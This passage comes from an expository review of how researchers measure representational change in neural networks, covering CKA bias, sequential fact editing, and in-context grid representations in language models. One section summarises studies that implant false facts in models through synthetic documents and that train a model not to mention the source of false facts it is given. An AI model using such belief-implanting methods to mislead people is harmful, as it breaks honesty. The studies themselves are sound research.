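CKA is also biased upwards when there are few items and many features. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it then approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data. If two layers each have p independent random features and are compared on n images, CKA is roughly p/(p + n). With 512 features, that is 0.84 for 100 images and 0.05 for 10,000.

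This bias can hide a complete change of encoding when an investigator compares a network before and after learning. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias and can fall below zero. The number of images matters for other reasons too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA settled with about 10,000 images, while a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

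The amount of training data also affects how alike two separately trained networks become. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, solved this exactly for a simple linear network, using correlation and a measure based on nearest neighbours instead of CKA. With n training examples, d inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio S, the correlation between what two such networks learn is

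ρ = S / (S + 1/(n/d − 1))

when n is larger than d. For S = 1 and 200 inputs, ρ is 0.09 with 220 examples, 0.5 with 400 and 0.9 with 2,000. Two networks can therefore learn the same task from equally good data and still look unrelated. Umar and Laio also found that closer alignment did not necessarily go with better generalisation.

### A running sum that seems to mature

The comparisons so far have been between states for the same images. Some studies instead compare a system's whole state from one moment to the next, which can make simply storing more look like a maturing representation.

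Suppose an agent turns each document it reads into a vector of length 1, and its state is the sum of all the vectors so far. The documents are unrelated, so their vectors are at right angles. After n documents the state has length √n, and after the next it has length √(n + 1). The inner product of the two states is n, so their cosine similarity is

n / (√n·√(n + 1)) = √(n/(n + 1))

The similarity is 0.71 after 1 document, 0.95 after 9 and 0.995 after 99. It rises only because each new document is a smaller part of the total. The agent encodes the hundredth document exactly as it would have on the first day, and it would end in the same state if it had read everything in a different order. On a graph, though, it seems to change rapidly at first and then settle into a stable view of the world.

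The same agent can also seem to recover from a shock. If, after 99 documents, it receives an unrelated one with a vector of length 10, similarity drops to √(99/199), or 0.71. With the next ordinary document, similarity rises to √(199/200), or 0.997, higher than before the shock because the total is now larger.

Subramanian (2026) reports this pattern in *Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent*. The agent reads a growing collection of texts over eight runs, and Subramanian compares its state after each run with its state after the previous run. He describes an early plastic phase, stabilisation, a "bounded" response to an unfamiliar document in run 5, and recovery. The agent's state is a list of token counts scaled to a standard length, so it is very close to the running sum above, except that the agent's documents share some words.

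| Run | Tokens already counted | New tokens | New as a share of old | Similarity to previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 38 | 79% | 0.9411 |
| 3 | 86 | 33 | 38% | 0.9755 |
| 4 | 119 | 34 | 29% | 0.9868 |
| 5 | 153 | 240 | 157% | 0.8957 |
| 6 | 393 | 37 | 9% | 0.9831 |
| 7 | 430 | 34 | 8% | 0.9958 |
| 8 | 464 | 33 | 7% | 0.9984 |

Similarity falls as the share of new tokens rises, except that runs 4 and 6 are in the wrong order. The document in run 5 had mostly new vocabulary, but it was also longer than everything before it combined, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of vocabulary and length on the drop in similarity.

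The reported similarities are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. In run 2 the vocabulary grew from 44 to 73 tokens, so at least 29 of the 38 new tokens had no earlier entry. If the state held plain counts, the similarity would be below 0.9 no matter which tokens the other nine repeated. Perhaps the program counted the old documents again on each run, which would make the state look even more stable.

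Subramanian presents the agent as a simple baseline and says that the measure does not assess performance. The baseline is useful because it shows how much apparent stabilisation comes from counting alone. But the agent has no task, and each token keeps its own fixed entry. By the definitions used here, the agent accumulates, and running it eight times, or any number of times, would be iteration. The same caution applies to neural networks, since engineers often reduce the size of the training steps over time, which by itself makes successive copies of a network more alike.

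### What to measure alongside a score

A similarity score means little without a baseline. For a system that accumulates, the running sum provides one. For the classifier, an investigator could train a second copy on task A for as long as the first trains on task B, then compare how much each changes. Animal studies need the same control because representations drift over time. Both comparisons should use the same images, several thousand if possible, and a version of CKA corrected for small samples.

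The score also needs two tests of behaviour, one with the old readout and one with a new readout trained on a few examples.

| Old readout on task A | New readout on task A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Any change in encoding did not matter for A |
| Fails | Works | The features are still useful, but the old readout no longer fits them |
| Fails | Fails | The network has lost the information, or a simple readout can no longer reach it |

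After task B, the ResNet is mostly in the second row. To find out whether the useful features date from task A, the investigator would have to give the same new readout to a network trained only on task B. She would have to intervene on the ResNet's activity to find out whether it uses those features itself.

A relearning test can show that training on task B left a network better able to learn task A, which neither the similarity score nor the readouts show. Ramasesh and colleagues trained one set of networks on A for 270 epochs, and another on A for 90, B for 90 and A again for 90. The second set's accuracy on A dropped sharply during training on B, but it recovered quickly once training on A resumed and ended higher than the first set's, most clearly in ResNet. An investigator who stopped after B would have recorded only low similarity and forgetting. The extra images in B may be enough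 to explain the gain. To attribute it to the new encoding, the investigator would need a comparison network that had seen the same images but kept its old features.

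## Facts written one at a time into a language model's weights

Investigators used the image classifier to study how much of one task a network retains after training on another. In a language model, they can study a single fact. If a model's weights are changed so that it outputs that a certain metal melts when cooled, it may have only stored one more sentence, or it may also have changed how it encodes metals and melting. The investigator chooses the fact and can test the model before and after the change, but nobody knows in advance which internal states should change.

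Early tests showed that a model can state a new fact without being able to use it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Around the same time, the benchmarks RippleEdits and MQuAKE showed that a model's answers about the consequences of a fact often stay the same after researchers change that fact in the model. More recently, researchers have studied why this happens and how learning many facts in a row affects a model.

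### Twenty invented facts in sequence

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts, one after another, into models from the Qwen3 family with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the facts conflicted with what the models already knew. For each fact, the researchers usually trained a fresh adapter and merged its extra weights into the model before starting on the next:

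θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change learned from fact i. The procedure is the same for each fact, but it starts from weights that already include the changes from all earlier facts. The test questions do not state the fact, so the model has to get it from its weights.

The researchers compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied example training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

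One of the facts was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The five types of test question run roughly as follows:

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When is Zorvathine solid, and when is it liquid? | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | If the temperature falls under −10 °C, what does Zorvathine do? | It melts |
| Application | What would turn a solid piece of Zorvathine into liquid? | Cooling it to under −10 °C |
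| Composition | Could someone keep liquid nitrogen in a vessel made of Zorvathine? | No, the vessel would melt |
| Counterfactual | Does Zorvathine react to cold as ordinary metals do? | No, it melts |

The first two types of question ask for the fact itself. The composition question also requires something the model had already learned, that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold.

### Stating a fact and using it

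O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that contains the fact but does not answer the question. If the model responds to the question about the vessel with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C", it passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. The accuracy gap is lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy, so a large gap means the model often states a fact without using it to answer the question.

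The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. This held for both model sizes, and also when the researchers trained all the smaller model's weights instead of an adapter. Increasing training on repeated statements from 24 to 192 steps did not consistently improve answers to application, composition or counterfactual questions.

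The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model might have learned some of the test answers during training. To check this, the researchers trained it on 24 varied prompts that only required it to recall or restate the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The model could therefore use the fact in ways its training had not demonstrated, perhaps because the varied wording kept it from associating the fact with only one sentence.

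In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached trainable memory tables to GPT-2, a much smaller model, and wrote 50 invented facts into them, one sentence per fact. The model then completed all 50 sentences correctly, but when it was asked questions about the same facts, the right words appeared in only 5.3 to 28.7 percent of its answers on average, depending on how the memory was trained. No answer passed the strict test, although that test also fails correct answers that appear inside a longer sentence.

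### What later facts do to earlier ones

After the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested the model on the first nineteen, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Strict accuracy was 1 percent when the model had learned all the facts from repeated statements and 46 percent when it had learned them all from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent. Distillation, in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, preserved 13 to 31 percent.

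The researchers tested whether varied examples store a fact more securely. They wrote each of 24 facts in both ways, then wrote the same ten later facts in both ways. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the ten later facts were written.

| | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact from repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
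| Original fact from varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the original fact changed retention by −2.4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. How long a fact stays usable therefore depends mostly on later training. A test of persistence has to specify that training, because the same stored fact can look secure or fragile depending on it.

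Part of the difference may come from the size of the updates. Training on repeated statements changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and the experiment did not control for this. Overlap between updates seems a less likely cause, because accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7 percent with a penalty that cut the overlap by more than half and 44.4 percent without it.

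The researchers also looked for traces of facts that the model seemed to have forgotten. They measured the log-probability the model gave to a standard statement of each fact, and calculated how much of the increase from learning remained. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69 percent of the increase remained. For example, if learning had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, it would now be about −19.

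Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model may still store the old fact but respond with a newer one, much as the image classifier kept useful features that its old readout could no longer use. The evidence is weaker here because the researchers did not recover the lost facts. Training on other invented facts might also make any sentence of that kind more probable, just as an adapter trained on random strings needed fewer bits for strings it had never seen. A comparison with similar statements that the model never learned would help rule this out.

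Some of the forgetting may also come from general damage to the model. After it was trained on twenty facts through varied examples, its average score on a set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model that answers questions about an invented fact might still treat it differently from what it learned in its original training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They measured what they called belief depth by how far a fact's effects extend (generality), how well it withstands challenge (robustness), and how closely the model's internal states resemble those for true statements.

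To implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which directly alters the weights thought to store an association.

To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakery kitchens, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, among other tasks. Both the documents and the prompt usually led the model to apply the false fact, except when the fact was egregiously false. AlphaEdit performed poorly.

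In the robustness tests, researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on documents containing the fact usually held to it, while models given it in a prompt often gave it up. In a separate test with six facts in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. But a model could accept a fact in one setting and reject it in another. For example, after training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

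To test internal representation, the researchers trained linear probes on 200 true and false general knowledge questions. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted fact as true and the original one as false. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts and 20 others that were not implanted. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of these facts at a time and tested it on the remaining one. This method detected most of the false facts, but missed all those on events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five on earlier events.

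The model may believe the fact even when a probe can detect a difference. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect the probe responded to this.

The probe results are some evidence of re-encoding, since the model's internal states for "350 °F" and "450 °F" seem to have swapped positions along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. But this evidence covers only the implanted fact, not the rest of what the model knows about baking, and the probes did not test whether the model uses what they detected.

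The success on distant consequences is also hard to interpret. The 40,000 documents, at about 500 tokens each, contain some 20 million tokens about one fact, and were based on a description that included supporting arguments and possible implications. Some of the test answers may therefore have been close to text in the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that making the same number of documents more varied substantially improved answers about indirect consequences but had little effect on answers to direct questions. This agrees with the results on varied examples in Qwen3, but the improvement could mean either that the model integrated the fact better or that the documents covered more of its consequences.

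A model can pass many of these tests without storing the particular fact in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then used the tag to give the model facts it had not been trained on, and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

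On questions about causes and estimates, this model often came close to one trained specifically on the fact, though it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged. Generality tests therefore cannot show whether the weights have changed to store a fact, but removing the tag can, because this model then has no access to the fact. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. This improved some scores, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

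### Correct revisions and collateral errors

When a model learns that a footballer has changed teams, it should probably also revise the league he plays in, but not his nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures wanted and unwanted changes separately. Its positive ripple rate is the share of connected facts needing revision that the model gets right after the update. Its negative ripple rate is the share of facts needing no revision that the model got right before the update but gets wrong afterwards.

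Across five methods of editing the model GPT-J, the average positive rate was 62.5 percent and the average negative rate was 64.7 percent. If an update has ten connected facts that should change and ten that should not, these rates give about six correct revisions and six new errors. An investigator who counted only changed answers would find at least twelve among the twenty facts, and might conclude that the model had thoroughly reorganised its knowledge of the subject.

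Collateral errors can also appear far from the updated fact. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking those that share an entity. They trained models on changes such as making Lyon the capital of France, then asked about facts one to five links away that the models had got right before the update. In Qwen3.5-9B, without any measures to protect existing knowledge, 93.9 percent of these answers became wrong at one link and 79.6 percent at two. At five links, 74.6 percent became wrong, although very few facts that far away should depend on the update.

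Facts were more likely to become wrong if their answer was an entity that many other facts point to. Similar names did not explain the errors. Across about 139,000 pairs of entities, the correlation between name similarity and whether the answer became wrong was only 0.05.

It is less clear how much of the damage spreads through the connections between facts. The error rate was barely lower at five links away than at two, and when the researchers made the model keep its answers to a few popular but unconnected questions, the average error rate dropped from 79.8 to 68.0 percent. In a separate test of 100 simultaneous updates, Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9 percent of its correct answers to questions that shared no entities with the updates. The researchers used 50 unrelated questions in the main experiment to check for a general collapse. Measuring a larger set of unconnected facts in the same way as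 the connected ones would show how much of the error spreads along the graph.

The results also depend on which connected facts are tested. AlphaEdit had the highest negative ripple rate of the five methods on GPT-J, at 71.2 percent. But Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that it preserved 93 to 99 percent of correct answers about unrelated facts and about other subjects with the same relation, such as other people's citizenship. The two results come from different models and updates, but one likely reason for the difference is that AlphaEdit ties its change to the named subject, so the change is more likely to damage other facts about that subject.

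### What a correct composed answer proves

Composition questions seem to offer the best evidence that a new fact has become part of what a model knows. But Shi separates two kinds. Suppose a model learns that Lena Hart, who wrote a certain novel, is now a citizen of Japan. The question "Which country is the novel's author a citizen of?" ends in the new fact, so the model only has to work out who the author is and then say "Japan", as it did in training. The question "Who is the head of state of Lena Hart's country?" uses the new fact as an intermediate step, so the model has to get from Japan to its head of state without saying "Japan" first.

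Shi trained three models on statements of new facts, with six paraphrases of each statement. The models then answered 81 to 89 percent of the first kind of question correctly, but only about 30 percent of the second kind. With their original facts, they had answered 51 to 54 percent of the second kind correctly. In one widely used test set, 241 of 300 cases were of the first kind, so a model could score well overall while doing poorly on the second.

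To find the cause, Shi examined the model's internal state at the end of a phrase like "Lena Hart's country". This state was closer to the model's state for the new country than to its state for the old one in 23 percent of questions before training and only 38 percent after. Shi then replaced it with the original model's state when reading the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The model's knowledge about Japan was intact, but the new fact was not in a form that let the model use that knowledge.

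Shi's remedy adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and w weights the added terms. L_read is the squared distance between the state for "Lena Hart's country" and the original model's state for "Japan", divided by the squared length of the "Japan" state. L_keep measures how far the states for other people's countries have moved. With both terms, accuracy on the second kind of question rose to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than the models had achieved with their original facts.

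The method writes the new fact in the encoding the model already uses for countries, and it penalises changes to what the model stores about other people. Composition improves because the new fact fits this existing encoding, so a correct composed answer is not evidence that the model has re-encoded related knowledge. A model that passes such a test has done more than store a sentence, because its other knowledge can use the new fact, but it may still only be adding facts to what it already knew.

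The model's state for "Lena Hart's country" changed because the fact changed. Correcting a wrong entry in a table of sums likewise changes the entry but leaves the table working as before. The monkeys did something similar during reassociation, when they used existing activity patterns for different movements. The model's change could still be said to meet all three criteria for reorganisation, since the model already had a state for the country, that state is now different, the model's answers depend on it, and the model can answer questions that were not in the training data. A test for re-encoding should therefore look at familiar items whose correct answers the update leaves alone.

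The question about the Zorvathine vessel is probably easier than Shi's second kind. It names the metal, and the model can state the metal's melting point before comparing it with the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Shi's models had only ten tokens for most answers, which left little room to work through the steps. A model that succeeds on one kind of composition question may therefore fail on another.

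Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about facts that were not updated. They compared how strongly models attended to the entity in questions about neighbouring facts before and after an update. When the updated fact was popular, attention changed more and errors generally increased more. The models therefore processed some related questions differently, but this change came with more errors, not an ability to handle new cases.

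To test whether learning that Zorvathine melts when cooled reorganises a model's knowledge, an investigator could compare the model's internal states for iron, ice and mercury before and after it learns the fact. As a control, a second copy of the model would learn an unrelated invented fact from the same amount of text. If the first copy had come to encode melting as something that either heating or cooling can cause, its states for the three substances might change relative to one another, even though its answers about them stayed correct. The investigator would then undo that change to see whether the answers about Zorvathine got worse. She could also teach both copies about a second metal that melts when cooled. If the first copy learned this faster, and lost the advantage when she undid the change in encoding, that would be evidence that the earlier fact had affected the model's later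 learning.

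## Words arranged on a grid in a prompt: changed geometry and whether it is used

A language model can learn new relations between familiar words from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In one example, a model's internal states for sixteen ordinary words come to form a grid. Researchers agree that the grid appears, but since 2025 they have argued over whether the model uses it to answer or whether it is a side effect of copying words from earlier in the prompt.

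### A walk over sixteen words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of visited words as its prompt. The prompt did not mention the grid.

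After each word, the researchers added up the probability that the model gave to the valid next words, which were the current word's neighbours on the grid. A word has three neighbours on average, so guessing at random among the sixteen words would score 3/16, or about 19 percent. In a later reproduction, the model reached about 90 percent after roughly 1,000 words.

To see how the model encoded the words, Park and colleagues averaged its internal states for each word over the last 50 positions. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the averages differ most. In a late layer, the averages formed a recognisable grid when plotted along the two directions with the most variation. The researchers also arranged words in a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, presumably because both are fruit, but in a later layer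 they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

Dirichlet energy measures how well the states fit the arrangement:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It is also zero if every word has the same state, so researchers often divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words.

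The energy fell as the prompt grew, and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this allows it to do the task. They suggested that it implicitly minimises energy. But a side effect can also appear before the behaviour it accompanies, so the order of events does not show that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task. The sudden rise in accuracy does not show this either, for the reasons given in the discussion of the balance scale.

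### A baseline for memorisation

The obvious alternative is that the model remembers which words followed the current one. To test this, Park and colleagues calculated the probability that the current word has already occurred among l earlier ones, treating these as independent draws from n words:

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

A stricter version requires the word to have occurred at least twice:

p₂ = p₁ − (l/n)·((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹

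With 25 distinct words, p₁ rises from 0.87 after 50 words of the prompt to 0.98 after 100, and p₂ rises from 0.60 to 0.91. The model's accuracy on a grid of 25 words or a ring of 50 rose slowly at first and then faster, unlike either curve. Park and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not explain the model's performance. On hexagonal grids, the model's accuracy was generally below both curves.

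This baseline describes a perfect copier, which scores perfectly once a word has occurred once or twice. A real copying mechanism might at first give only a little probability to a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt, and more as the pair recurs. The mismatch therefore rules out perfect copying but not gradual copying. A better null model would be based on a mechanism that language models are known to contain.

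### Weekdays in a new order

Park and colleagues also used words that already had a strong structure. Language models tend to encode the days of the week as a ring in their usual order. The researchers shuffled the days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it.

The old ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. The Dirichlet energy for the new ring fell only in those two components. The model's answers reflected the usual order at first, then switched to the new one as the prompt grew, even though the old ring was still the stronger pattern.

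A plot of only the first two components would not have shown what the model had learned. CKA could also fail to detect it, because the largest differences between the days still followed the usual order of the week. The size of a pattern in the internal states is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

Park and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses this geometry. They took the model's state at the last word of a walk and changed its first two components to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the change and 16 percent with a random change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68 percent. They described the analysis as preliminary and the components' causal role as partial.

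The intervention doesn't show that the model uses a map. Moving the state for "apple" to the position of "sand" may simply make later layers process the current word as "sand". A model that stores only which words have followed "sand" would then also predict the neighbours of "sand".

### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had studied a mechanism that could do this kind of copying. It is made of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the prompt to another. Two types of head work together in an induction circuit. Suppose the walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple":

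1. When the model first reads "bird", a previous-token head copies information about the word before it. The state at "bird" now also records that "apple" came just before.
2. When "apple" occurs again, an induction head searches the earlier positions for one that records "apple" as the preceding word, and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" to the current position, which makes "bird" a more likely prediction.

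Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so a word copied in this way is always a valid answer. If "house" has also followed "apple", the model can divide the probability between "bird" and "house" without representing the grid.

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argued that this mechanism explains both the model's accuracy and the grid in its states. He ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved like each type of head on repeated random sequences. He then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model did the grid task.

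| Heads removed | Accuracy on the grid task |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads of other types | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

The random heads are an essential control for general damage. The ranking also came from sequences unrelated to the grid, so Arditi did not pick the heads for their effect on this task.

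Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid as well as the answers. This fits both accounts, since building a map would also require information about which words had been next to each other. Removing the top 32 induction heads is more informative, because the grid survived while accuracy fell to 40 percent. The grid is therefore not enough to produce good answers. It might still contribute to them, and accuracy continued to rise with longer prompts after the induction heads were removed.

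### How mixing neighbours makes a grid

Arditi's explanation of the geometry starts from the first step of the induction circuit. If a previous-token head adds something of "apple" to the state for "bird", the two states become more alike. Over a long walk, each word follows all its neighbours, so its average state comes to contain a little of each of them. He modelled this with one round of mixing:

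ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

Take four words on a line, A–B–C–D, and let their original states a, b, c and d be unit vectors at right angles to each other. After mixing they are

- A: a + b
- B: b + (a + c)/2
- C: c + (b + d)/2
- D: d + c

Before mixing, the dot product of A with each of the other three words was 0. It is now 1.5 with B, 0.5 with C and 0 with D, so similarity falls with distance along the line. The squared distance between any two words was 2 before mixing, and neighbouring pairs accounted for half the total over all pairs (6 out of 12). They now account for only 2 out of 11. The normalised Dirichlet energy has therefore fallen from 0.50 to 0.18, although mixing only added part of each word's neighbours to it.

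Arditi did the same with sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed no structure in the original vectors but a clear 4×4 grid after one round of mixing. He also found signs of mixing in the real model. For example, when "math" followed "plane", the state for "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

This null model is much stronger than the memorisation curves because it predicts both the internal states and the answers. It also shows that neither a grid in a PCA plot nor a fall in Dirichlet energy is evidence that a model has inferred a grid. Researchers have begun to plot accuracy against what copying could achieve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, marks the prompt lengths at which copying a previously seen successor becomes possible.

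The model is incomplete, as Arditi acknowledged. Real heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it, and a language model has many layers that process the result. The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more occurrences would sharpen the grid at first, but Park and colleagues' plots averaged over at most the last 50 positions, so this can't explain much later changes in the plots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that induction is more complex in models with more layers than the small ones in which researchers first worked it out.

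### Removing the grid

If the grid is only a by-product, removing it should not affect the model's answers. Ransome tested this on the same model in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a 2026 personal blog post that has not been peer reviewed. He ran the task ten times with the same words in the same places and combined the resulting PCA directions into one three-dimensional subspace. He then removed everything in that subspace from the model's states. Average accuracy over ten long prompts fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent. When he removed a random three-dimensional subspace instead, accuracy was 89.7 percent.

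Ransome also removed the top 32 "copy heads", apparently the ones Arditi called previous-token heads, which reduced accuracy to 28 percent. Removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20 percent, close to chance. He concluded that these heads do most of the work and that the geometry is a significant part of how they do it. (His post reports Arditi as finding that the loss of induction heads destroys the geometry, but Arditi found this only for previous-token heads.)

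The 20-point drop is good evidence that the model uses something in that subspace, but the control is weak. A random three-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional state contains on average less than a thousandth of its variation, so removing one changes almost nothing. A stricter control would remove a part of the state that contains as much variation as the grid subspace but is unrelated to the grid. The experiment also shares a problem with Park and colleagues' intervention, because the directions that arrange the words on a grid also help to distinguish them. Without those directions, the model may identify the word it has just read less reliably, which would make it worse at copying too.

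Ransome also found that when he moved the same words to new places, the grid appeared in an almost unrelated subspace. This supports neighbour mixing, because if each word's state contains parts of its neighbours, the subspace has to change when the neighbours do. If the model instead placed words on a general-purpose map, one might expect the map to stay in roughly the same subspace.

In the preprint *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used better controls and reached a mixed conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts from either a grid or a ring of the same sixteen words. They computed the average difference between the model's states on grid and ring prompts, then added this "grid minus ring" direction to its state at the end of new ring prompts. At the largest strength they tried, this shifted the model's preferences 45 percent of the way from ring neighbours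 to grid neighbours. A random direction of the same size shifted them 2 percent of the way, and a direction calculated with the grid and ring labels shuffled had almost no effect.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the final state of a ring prompt with that of a grid prompt ending in the same word. In layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99 percent of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. They took this as evidence against pure copying. But the grid prompt was 1,400 words long and must have contained nearly every pair of neighbours many times. By layer 30 the model may already have copied the correct next words from the grid prompt, so the replacement may have transferred those predictions rather than a representation of the grid.

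When they mixed walks from both arrangements in one prompt, PCA showed the grid and the ring in separate subspaces. They argued that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend, but they did not report a simulation of neighbour mixing on the same walks, which would test this. Their normalised Dirichlet energy also rose slightly, from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, although a better fit should have lowered it. Overall, they think induction circuits and a representation of the wider structure work together. The steering result suggests that a signal distinguishing the two arrangements plays some role, but it is weaker evidence that this signal is a map.

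An easier test would use steps the model has seen in only one direction. If "bird" has followed "apple" but "apple" has never followed "bird", an induction circuit has no earlier example of the step from "bird" to "apple" to copy. A model that represents the two words as neighbours could still predict it. This test is possible only early in a walk, before most pairs have occurred in both orders.

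### A task that copying cannot solve

All the experiments so far used the task that had produced the grid. Copying is enough to do that task, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a model can use the new encoding for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do so in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, so the same representation can be deployable in one task but not in another. It is flexibly deployable if it plays such a role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

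They studied four open-weight models, three from the Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13b, with words arranged on grids or lines. In one experiment they changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued a walk that began their own reply, but often failed to give a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the reply. Poorer encoding was not the cause, since the states fitted the arrangement about equally well in both cases. An induction circuit should have this difficulty because it looks up what followed the current token, which is no longer a word from the walk.

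Their main test, adaptive world modelling, added examples of a rule after the walk. Each example paired a word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to complete a new pair. The two words in a pair were never adjacent, so the model had to combine steps or use positions rather than copy a word that came next in the walk.

All four models struggled. They did best on the 4×4 grid, with about 40 percent accuracy. Guessing among all sixteen words would give only 6 percent, but a model can get a third right without using the grid. The eight pairs that follow the rule use each word exactly once, so six examples and the question rule out thirteen words and leave three to guess from.

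Lepori and colleagues checked whether the rule was too difficult. When they listed each word with its coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, in some cases above 75 percent, so the models could learn the rule from examples if they had the map in a usable form. The researchers also found that the states for words in the examples fitted the grid less well than the states for the same words in the walk. The grid structure had not fully carried over to the examples, where the models needed it, and the researchers concluded that it was "largely inert".

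They then tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words were on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The two Gemini models reached the maximum score when given the coordinates. Without the coordinates, they could often identify that a walk came from a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, which does not require working out where any word is. Telling the models the size of the grid and that the rule depended on position improved their scores, but not to the maximum.

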